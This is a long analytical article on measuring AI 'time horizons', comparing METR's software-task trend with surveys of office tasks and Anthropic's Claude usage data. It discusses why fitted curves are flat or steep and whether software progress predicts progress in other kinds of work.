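Newer models did better than older ones by about the same margin at every task length. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, but their advantage in log-odds was half as large on 40-hour tasks as on ten-minute tasks.

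### Why the horizon becomes unstable

The log-odds of success are zero at the 50% time horizon, so for a curve of the form a − b · log₁₀ T the horizon is given by:

log₁₀ T = a / b

Raising a by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a success rate near 50%. The same change multiplies the horizon by 2.3 when b is 0.27, but by only 1.12 when b is about 2, METR's average slope.

On the July curve, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is 2.5 seconds, whereas on METR's suite the two horizons differ by a factor of about five. No task in the survey takes 2.5 seconds, so the 80% figure is an artefact of extending a nearly flat line far beyond the data.

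To track progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted a second curve to the leading models of each quarter, with a term for release date. In the July version it is:

log-odds of success = 0.44 + 0.41 · R − 0.31 · log₁₀ T

R is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023. Solving this equation for the July rows and setting them beside the figures published in March shows how differently the two measures behave:

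| Leading models of | Version | Success on a 3.5-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | March | 50% | 3 to 4 hours |
| Second quarter of 2024 | July | 57% | About 30 hours |
| Third quarter of 2025 | March | 65% | About a week |
| Third quarter of 2025 | July | 69% | About 1,400 hours |

More data moved the estimated success rates by only four to seven percentage points, but the horizon for the same quarter of 2024, meaning the task length at which models succeed half the time, grew more than eightfold. The horizon for late 2025 implies that models succeed half the time on projects that take a person eight months and have an answer of at most 700 words. Ninety percent of the time estimates in the survey were 25 hours or less, so the eight-month figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Mertens and colleagues kept the headline of the July version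 within the range of real tasks by quoting success rates of 60% and 70% on 1.5-hour tasks.

The choice of passing grade has an even larger effect. The researchers' March fits for all models give these results:

| Passing grade | Success on a 3-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (minimally sufficient) | 60% | 55 hours |
| 8 or more (average) | 49% | 2 hours |
| 9 (superior) | 25% | Under a second |

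Requiring average work instead of barely acceptable work lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points but shortens the time horizon by a factor of nearly 30.

Slopes affect METR's own estimates in the same way, though much less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a penalty that METR mistakenly applied to steep slopes slightly flattened all its curves. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and generally shortened the 80% horizons of all models.

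### Why progress looks both fast and gradual

A doubling time depends on the slope as well as on how fast the models improve. If the log-odds of success rise by d each year, the horizon doubles in:

D = b · log₁₀ 2 / d

With a slope b of 0.31 and a yearly improvement d of 0.41, the doubling time D is 0.23 years, or 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's 89 days for software. But D is small mainly because b is small. Mertens and colleagues got a b of 1.08 when they refitted the data of Kwa and colleagues, and with that slope the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. They acknowledge that a nearly flat line shifted slightly upwards would have an extremely fast doubling rate, and they prefer to track success rates on tasks of a fixed length.

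Measured by the odds of success on tasks of a given length, AI systems improved more slowly on office tasks than on METR's suite. The odds on office tasks grew about 1.5-fold a year. For an agent with METR's average slope, the odds triple in a year if its horizon doubles every 196 days and grow 12-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The comparison is rough, because the office figure averages several leading models per quarter and noise in the ratings would shrink that figure. Comparing only the doubling times would instead suggest that AI was improving faster on office work than on software.

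Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a "crashing wave", in which models suddenly become able to do tasks of a certain length, and their own a "rising tide", in which success rates rise more gradually. On the office tasks, a success rate p rises by roughly d · p · (1 − p) a year, where d is the yearly increase in the log-odds of success. The gain is about 10 percentage points a year when p is 60%. If d stayed constant, going from 23% to 77% would take almost six years. On METR's suite, the same increase takes four doublings of the time horizon, or between one and two years.

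The flat slope means that success rates on short and long tasks rise together, but it does not by itself make the rise gradual. For a task of fixed length, the log₁₀ T term is constant, so how fast the success rate rises depends only on d. The rise is slow because the yearly gain is only 0.41, which the researchers measured over little more than a year of model releases.

Success rates on individual tasks may also change suddenly while the average rises smoothly. On METR's suite, GPT-5 often succeeded at a task every time or failed every time. If models do the same on office tasks, a single new model could take some tasks from impossible to easy. Mertens and colleagues expect workers to see automation coming, but a smooth average across thousands of tasks is weak evidence for what any one worker will experience.

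The flat curve also delays high reliability. If the July trend continued, the success rate on a 2.75-hour task, the survey median, would not reach 98% until about 2033. Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper bound, since limits on computing and slower algorithmic progress could slow improvement. They also warn that a different type of curve could give quite different dates for success rates near 100%.

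Mertens told Murray that people should not read the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today. Every example included the information needed to complete the task, which a company would have to gather and connect to the model. Occupations that are easy to survey are probably over-represented, and they may be easier to automate. Deploying a system could also cost more than it saves, especially for small firms.

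### Horizons from the use of Claude

Anthropic's data come from work that people chose to give to Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The sample covers one week in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read each transcript, estimated how long the task would take a person working alone and judged whether the work had succeeded.

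The researchers then averaged these figures for each O*NET task and fitted a straight line. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. Appel and colleagues compare the 3.5-hour figure with METR's estimates of two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about five for Claude Opus 4.5. In the chat data, success fell much more slowly and the line reached 50% at about 19 hours, but that figure is an extrapolation. Claude estimated that the work in the average conversation would take a person 3.1 hours.

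Even the task length at which API success falls to 50% depends on how the data are weighted. The average API record involved 1.7 hours of human work, and Claude judged 49% of the records successful. A straight line fitted by least squares always passes through the averages of its data. If success falls with length in individual records too, a line through them would therefore cross 50% before 1.7 hours, less than half the published figure. The gap probably arises because a fit across O*NET tasks can give a rare task as much weight as a very common one, such as correcting software errors, which accounted for one in ten API records.

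Three features of the data also prevent a direct comparison with METR's suite.

METR gives every agent the same tasks, but Claude's users choose which tasks to bring, and they tend not to bring work they expect it to fail at. The observed success rates therefore probably overstate how often Claude would succeed across all work of the same length. If people respond to a better model by bringing harder work, its measured success may not rise at all, so repeated surveys of this kind cannot provide a doubling time.

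Chat users can break a long job into steps and correct Claude's mistakes as it works. The 19-hour figure therefore applies to a person and a model working together, with the person spending about 15 minutes per conversation by Claude's estimate. Each API record contains one request and one response, and some come from the middle of a longer session that the researchers could not reconstruct. Success in the API may therefore mean finishing one step of a larger job. Across the full samples, 67% of chat conversations succeeded, compared with 49% of API records. Appel and colleagues think the chance to clarify and correct may explain some of that gap, but the two groups of users also bring different tasks.

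Claude grades its own success. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and for the API it checked them on internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues claim only that the measures are directionally accurate. A transcript rarely shows whether the user's code worked later or the client accepted the report. AI judges can be far too generous, as they were on the Remote Labor Index, but the error on Claude's transcripts could be smaller or in the opposite direction. Claude also estimated how long the tasks would take a human, so a misleading transcript may distort both measures.

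Anthropic (2026) repeated the survey for a week in February that coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The main text of its March report does not update the 50% crossings, but it does report that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was still about three points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and four after adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country.

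Chat success falls from 67% on 3.1-hour tasks to 50% on 19-hour tasks, or roughly one percentage point per hour. A difference of three to five points between groups of users would therefore move the chat horizon by about three to five hours, even with the same model. Experienced users may succeed more often because they have learned to write better requests, or because people for whom Claude works well are more likely to keep using it.

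The mix of work in the sample also shifted in the February data. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of chat use, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. More coding moved to the API through Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. The length of an "API task" therefore depends partly on how a program divides its work.

### Explaining the difference from software

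The table shows the slopes on METR's scale. The estimate for Claude's API use assumes that a typical task takes 30 minutes in the shortest group and seven hours in the longest.

| Data | Length slope (β) |
|---|---|
| METR suite, average of separate fits for each model | 0.6 |
| METR suite, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Claude API use, November 2025 | About 0.16 |
| Office tasks, July 2026 version | 0.08 |
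| Computer and mathematical tasks only, March 2026 version | 0.08 |

Fitting one curve to models of very different ability flattens it, which may explain why the refitted slope is lower than METR's own. Pooling does not explain the office result, because Mertens and colleagues found that curves for individual models were not systematically steeper than the pooled one. METR's very short tasks do not explain it either, since removing the shortest ones changed the slope per tenfold increase in task length only from 1.08 to 0.99.

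Noisy time estimates probably explain part of the difference. Each estimate came from one worker, usually after reading the AI answers, and random errors in task length flatten any fitted curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting from a slope of 1.08 and adding errors to the task lengths. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. Estimates from workers who failed one attention check also produced almost the same slope as estimates from those who failed none.

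The simulation leaves out errors in the ratings, which also flatten the curve. If office workers were as unreliable as GDPval's graders appear to be, each judging about 82% of answers correctly, rating errors alone would shrink the slope by roughly a third. Smaller errors in the times would then be enough to explain the rest of the flattening, but they would still have to be large.

Lenient grading explains much of the high success rate, but not why success falls so little as tasks get longer. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.31 when the passing grade was a minimally sufficient answer, 0.30 when it was an average one and 0.23 when it was a superior one, so stricter grading did not make the decline steeper. A grader who only reads an answer may still miss faults that would appear when someone used it, and longer projects have more places for such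 faults.

Mertens and colleagues put more weight on the type of task. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while office tasks often have many acceptable ones. They also offer a variant of the chain-of-steps explanation, in which the number of critical steps in a task of length T is proportional to T^γ. The slope is then γ/s, where s measures how much the number of steps a model can sustain varies from task to task. If s were the same in both settings and critical steps in software grew in proportion to time, γ in office work would be about 0.25, so an office task 16 times as long would contain only about twice as many critical steps.

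This fits some of the examples well. Each total on the restaurant bill depends on earlier sums, and in an answer that a worker rated as bad, one error with the price of an appetiser made two of the three bills wrong. The plan for a training programme, by contrast, consists mostly of parts that a writer can produce separately, such as selection criteria, a schedule and a list of risks. But s could be larger in office work. The flat curve would then reflect greater unexplained variation between tasks and provide little evidence about their steps.

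Subject matter cannot be the main explanation, because computer and mathematical tasks in the MIT study had a slope as flat as the rest. The form of the task seems to matter more. A model that writes one short answer from a complete brief never has to find a missing file, recover from a failed command or remember a decision made hours earlier, and these difficulties tend to accumulate in METR's longer tasks. The worker's estimate of a week for the training programme covers designing it properly, whereas the model only has to describe a design in 700 words.

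The Remote Labor Index is evidence against relying on this explanation alone, because its agents deliver finished products and their success did not fall with project length either. Its projects are so different that the skills they need may matter more than their length. Mixing different kinds of work does not seem to flatten the MIT curve, because comparing tasks within the same occupation made the slope even flatter.

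Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents the real files for a few hundred of the same O*NET tasks, requiring the finished spreadsheet, presentation or programme, and timing experienced workers on the same tasks. If the curve became steep, the short written answers would be the main reason it had been flat. If it stayed flat, human time would be a poor measure of difficulty for much office work, and a 50% horizon would have little meaning for that work even with better data.

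## Whether progress in software stands in for progress elsewhere

Forecasters can't get a stable time horizon from office tasks, so they often base forecasts for the wider economy on METR's software trend. This is reasonable only if something makes abilities in other fields grow along with ability in software.

### Abilities that rise together

Kwa and colleagues forecast when an AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had defined a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Ngo argued that such a system would surpass people at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues explain that their forecast covers only software tasks, so it does not predict when a one-month AGI will arrive.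 But they add that, given past correlations between different areas of AI performance, a model with a one-month software horizon "may be significantly generally capable".

This reasoning assumes that one general ability drives most of the gains in every field and that the software horizon tracks it. The assumption is plausible because larger training runs and better training methods tend to improve a model's mathematics, programming and writing together. METR also found in 2025 that computer-use horizons were far shorter than software horizons but were growing about as fast. In his interview with Filan, Rein said that the similar levels and doubling times in fields close to software gave the original result some validation.

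Benjamin Todd, who called METR's chart the most important graph in AI, concludes that AI is on track to handle messy tasks and will just take longer to get there. His evidence is that success rates on METR's messier tasks rose about as fast as on its cleaner ones. He acknowledges that none of those tasks was as messy as novel research, so he has to extrapolate to the work that matters most for his argument.

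Witkin doubts that the software trend is sound enough to extrapolate at all. METR had argued that the trend would hold even if its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. At one doubling every seven months, an error of that size shifts every date by about two years. Witkin replied that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. Engineers who specialise in such tasks might finish a long one much faster than METR's contractors did, but could save little time on a very short one. The range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR estimated, and the true doubling time longer.

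METR's own small comparison suggests the opposite. On its internal issues, contractors lagged maintainers more on short tasks than on longer ones, so using specialists' times would make growth look faster. But the sample is tiny, and nobody has compared the two groups on tasks of many hours, where Witkin's concern is greatest. METR's Kwa reports that random errors in the human times hardly changed the trend, but that does not rule out a systematic error. The best evidence against Witkin's conclusion is that studies with other human baselines, such as AISI's cybersecurity series, also found doubling times of a few months.

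Neither side of this dispute addresses other kinds of work. One reader replied to Witkin that METR's 2025 comparison had probably already refuted the prediction that exponential growth would be confined to software. The comparison does refute it for other benchmarks that a program can score, but its only real-world series, for Tesla's driving software, grew far more slowly.

### Testing the common factor

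High correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence of one general ability if all the benchmarks passed through the same filters. Suppose that a model's score on a machine-scored benchmark is x and its performance on work that no program can score is y:

x = g + v + e

y = g + w

In this model, g is general ability, v is skill at the kind of task a program can check, e is noise specific to one benchmark, and w is everything that affects only the other work. Developers can train models directly on checkable tasks, so v may vary a great deal between models. The table assumes the four terms are independent, with a variance of 0.5 for e and 1 for w.

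| Variance of general ability (g) | Variance of checkable skill (v) | Correlation between two benchmarks | Correlation between a benchmark and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The benchmarks agree with each other equally well in both rows, but they predict the other work far better in the first row. Adding more machine-scored benchmarks would not show which row is closer to the truth.

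Correlations across many years of models can also mislead. Models improved at almost everything between 2019 and 2026, so any two abilities will appear closely related. A fairer test compares models released at about the same time. OpenAI's scores for five recent models allow a crude version of this test, using rank correlation (1 means that two tests put the models in the same order). The correlation between Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and AutomationBench, which tests professional work, is 0.9. FrontierMath's correlations with these two tests are about 0.6 and 0.5. This suggests that skill with software tools carries over to other work done with such tools better than skill in mathematics does, although five models is a very small sample.

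Evidence from work that fails the usual filters is mixed. On the Remote Labor Index, which people grade, the odds of success rose at least as fast as on METR's suite, but the test conditions improved too. On the office tasks that workers rated, the odds grew much more slowly. Models fell short of people on the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in their latest update, which depend on judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's explanation that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Weak performance on these tasks at one date doesn't show how fast models are improving on them.

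Company data offer a more direct test of growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by Ramez Naam in November 2026, argues that records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. It also fell behind the scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress that relied partly on METR's trend. Naam attributes the gap to the selection of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

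If his reading is correct, the suite's growth rate does not carry over even to technical work at an AI company, where it should carry over most easily. But four months is a short period, and he compares the data with projections rather than with measured horizons on METR's tasks. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hold down the measured horizon. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

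A strong test would use tasks chosen to differ from those in the existing suites. When Filan suggested holding back a fifth of METR's tasks to see whether performance on the rest predicted performance on them, Rein replied that the held-out tasks should differ systematically, and that METR had not done this. Such tasks could include negotiating with a supplier, planning a clinic's rota or deciding which of several research projects to fund. People who would use the completed work could judge it, and researchers could run successive models on the same tasks with the same tools.

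The reader who replied to Witkin also asked critics to write down how far they expect the trend to generalise. Suppose that models complete 30% of a set of 100 such tasks today, and that success falls with task length at METR's average slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it did for software in early 2025, the success rate should be about 72% after a year. If it doubles every eight months, the rate should be about 51%. The difference is about three standard errors, so a test of this size could separate the two predictions. If three reviewers each spent an hour on every result, the two rounds would take about 600 hours, roughly a quarter of the time spent on human baselines for METR's original paper. A flatter slope would produce a smaller gain from the same doubling time, so the tasks would have to vary in length and people would have to be timed on them to measure the slope.

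### Software as a means of doing other work

Progress in software could also matter for other work even if it does not reflect general ability, because much of that work is done on computers. An agent that writes code can clean a sales database, produce charts or fill in hundreds of forms without using a mouse. This works only where the information is already in a form a program can access.

Epoch AI illustrated the difficulty with email in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour on METR's suite. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models could already write plausible ones, yet people still wrote their own. To answer a message about a possible job, for example, an AI system would have to know whether the recipient was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people had said. Giving a system access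 to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation would raise privacy and security problems.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the useful horizon further. Epoch AI estimated that a one-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to under a minute at 99%, though METR cautions that its data cannot support estimates at that success rate. Epoch AI also argued that a system able to do every one-second task could not automate the whole economy by dividing larger jobs into such tasks. Dividing a job creates new work, because the pieces depend on each other and it becomes hard to tell which one caused a failure. Epoch AI still accepted METR's evidence of exponential improvement on the kinds of task that software benchmarks capture, and it put more weight on the horizon's doubling time than on its length.

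Progress in software could also spread to other fields through AI research. On this view, sometimes called "coding is all you need", better coding agents speed up AI development, and the improved models then do better at everything. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale considers this hypothesis crucial to whether METR's results generalise and objects that METR never tested it. The blogger also argues that coding tasks often need less context and simpler environments than other valuable work, such as founding a company. Kwa and colleagues had written that AI research would likely be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours.

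The hypothesis holds only if coding agents speed up research, research labour is what limits AI progress, and the resulting models improve outside software. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, offers some evidence on the first two conditions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. People remained in control of the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

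Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Rein notes that developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI tools, which slowed them down by about 20%. Even if the estimate is accurate, the overall gain can be much smaller when AI speeds up only part of the process. If AI made half the process 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would run about 1.8 times faster, close to the measured figure. Rein has suggested that computing power and data could limit progress in this way, although METR found no sign at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

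The investigation provides almost no evidence on whether the gains reach other fields, because METR measured the acceleration with benchmark scores. If those benchmarks were filtered in the usual ways, the faster progress might be limited to checkable tasks.

### The last skills to be automated

METR is cautious because it thinks the date and speed of full automation, whether of AI research or the whole economy, probably depend on the last skills that AI systems acquire. The average across many skills can rise even if one of them barely improves. In his interview with Rein, Filan described a research process that needs five skills and said there is a huge difference between AI systems having four of them and having all five.

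His example can be made exact. If each skill takes a fifth of the working time, and AI does its share instantly while people do the rest, the work speeds up by a factor of 5 / (5 − k), where k is the number of skills that AI has:

| Skills that AI has | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 5 times |
| 5 | No limit from human labour |

Software suites are poor at detecting the skills that AI still lacks, because the skills it acquires last are likely to be among those that the suites' selection criteria leave out. AI can therefore saturate a suite while full automation is still far away.

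Rein agreed that Filan's concern was legitimate. He hoped METR's tasks were diverse enough that results on them would correlate with skills the suite does not measure, which is again the common-factor argument. Computer use, the one field with a short horizon in METR's 2025 comparison, has since improved at about the same pace as software, but its horizon is still shorter.

Companies can sometimes work around a skill that AI lacks. An agent that is bad at using a mouse can do without one if its employer connects it directly to the database, and Epoch AI notes that automation has often required companies to reorganise their work. This is much harder when the missing skill is judging which project is worth doing or keeping a client's trust. AI can also have large economic effects before it acquires the last skill, since a fivefold speed-up would transform most occupations. The last-skill argument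 is therefore a strong objection to using software trends to predict when work will be fully automated, but a weaker objection to using them to predict that AI will change a great deal of work.

### Three targets

How much these objections matter depends on what someone wants to forecast.

| Target | What METR's suite represents well | What it leaves out | Evidence that the growth rate carries over |
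|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Programming, debugging and experiments with clear goals | Choosing questions, designing evaluations, judging results | Fairly good for engineering, weak for judgement |
| Remote work | Self-contained technical tasks | Visual work, clients, colleagues, changing goals | Mixed |
| Whole economy | Technical tasks in a few occupations | Physical work, care, most management | Very weak |

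METR cares most about AI research because, as Rein explained, its main concern is AI systems doing most of the work behind AI progress, which could concentrate power in one organisation and leave evaluators unable to keep up. For that purpose, a suite can leave out nursing and sales tasks without a serious gap, but its poor coverage of research judgement matters. Models are still weak at research judgement, as the evaluations they designed for METR showed.

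A long software horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. Kwa points out that estimating the speedup requires data on how much time people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their work. Rein's rough threshold for greater concern was a horizon of 40 hours, at which developers might delegate week-long projects, but the 2025 trial made him less confident in it. Even forecasts confined to coding vary widely. Kwa found that changing one uncertain assumption about future growth in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, could move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

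**Remote work** includes much more than software, and METR's suite is a poor guide to how well AI performs on the rest of it, as the results for computer use and freelance projects show. The suite is a better guide to how fast AI is improving at work that agents can do with files and software tools than at work that depends on relationships or slow feedback, for which no one has published a trend.

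Epoch AI estimates that roughly 65% of tasks in the US economy cannot be done remotely. If AI time horizons in those fields differ from software's as widely as METR expects, a field's horizon could be 1,000 times shorter than software's and need about ten doublings to reach software's current level. That would take less than two and a half years at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 89 days, but more than 16 years at the rate measured for Tesla's driving software. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the actual rate in nursing, construction or teaching.
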